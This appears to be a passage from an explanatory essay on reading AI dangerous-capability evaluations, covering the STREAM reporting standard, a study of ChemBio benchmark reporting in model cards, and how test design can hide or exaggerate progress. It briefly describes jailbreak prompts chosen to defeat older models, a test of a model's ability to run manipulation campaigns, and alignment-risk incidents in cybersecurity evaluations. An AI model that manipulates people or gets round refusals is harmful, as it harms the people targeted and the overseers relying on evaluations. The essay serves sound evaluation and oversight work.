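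Two of the criteria concern the step from a narrow result to a general claim. One covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability, and whether the developer set them before testing. In the standard's invented example, a multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory troubleshooting, and science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A score of 60 per cent or more is only weak evidence that it has the skill, and leads to further testing. The other covers what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. If no plausible result would have changed it, the conclusion wasn't based on the tests.

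In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. The unmet criteria included full details of elicitation, sample questions and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, and the grading involved some judgement, so the results describe early reporting practice rather than violations of the standard.

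Reed and colleagues also found a case where the format of a test hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. The easier version may have reached its ceiling, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

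The comparison with people can matter just as much. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, and the chart showed moderate progress. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

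By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were stating some of these limits. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its report that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI also explains that its safety scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It says scores from older reports are generally not comparable because the tests and graders have changed.

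OpenAI also warns that the jailbreaks in its tests, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, were meant to defeat earlier models. It therefore expected those models to do badly. Choosing prompts this way can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each give in to 10 per cent of prompts, at random. If evaluators build a test from the prompts that defeated the old model, the old model will score 0 per cent and the new one about 90, although the two are equally robust.

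Anthropic reports testing whether its model can run campaigns to manipulate people. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a danger threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and its targets were simulated. These are good reasons not to conclude that the model is dangerous, but they also justify building a harder test, because this one can no longer provide evidence that the model is safe.

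Some verdicts depend on earlier verdicts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its risk assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic rated its newest model's alignment risk as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A developer that revises one verdict for a reason like this should also recheck any verdicts based on it.

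### When does a result expire?

The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time, but a developer still has to decide how long. STREAM sets no formal expiry date for results, but it asks developers to predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they will publish the weights.

A developer could use that prediction to set an expiry date for the result. The standard's sample report includes an invented prediction of a 1.3-fold improvement within three to four months of release. Suppose a model's score is half the worrying level and improves 1.3-fold every four months. The score will double, and so reach that level, after between ten and eleven months, so a cautious developer might let the result expire after six.

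Some events should invalidate a result early, such as the arrival of a much better tool or a rival's release that fills a gap in the model's abilities. Engineers in older industries expect this and, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains, maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning.

### A model scope statement

A short statement can keep a narrow result from growing as people repeat it. This one describes an invented test:

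> In March, evaluators tested whether Model X (version 2.1, safety filters off) helps people without laboratory training complete one harmless procedure. Within four weeks, 12 of the 200 people with the model succeeded, compared with 10 of the 200 with only the internet. The 90 per cent interval for the uplift was −3 to 5 percentage points, which is below the 10-point limit set beforehand. The test did not cover trained people, other procedures, models used in combination or later versions. The result is valid until 30 September.

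The safety filters need a mention because a version number may not identify what evaluators tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights and different safeguards. An overstated version of the same result might read:

> Rigorous testing shows that Model X cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. People who used it did no better than people who searched the internet, so it is safe to release.

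| Overstated wording | What the test supports | What the overstatement assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Model X" | Version 2.1, until 30 September | New versions and better tools will make no difference |
| "cannot help" | The uplift is probably below 10 points | A small uplift is no uplift, though 5 points would double the success rate |
| "anyone" | People without laboratory training | Trained people would gain no more than novices |
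| "make a biological weapon" | Complete one harmless procedure | Every route to a weapon requires the skill that this procedure tests |
| "did no better" | 12 successes against 10 | A difference too small to matter is the same as no difference |
| "safe to release" | Nothing | The model is harmless in every other way, alone or combined with other models |
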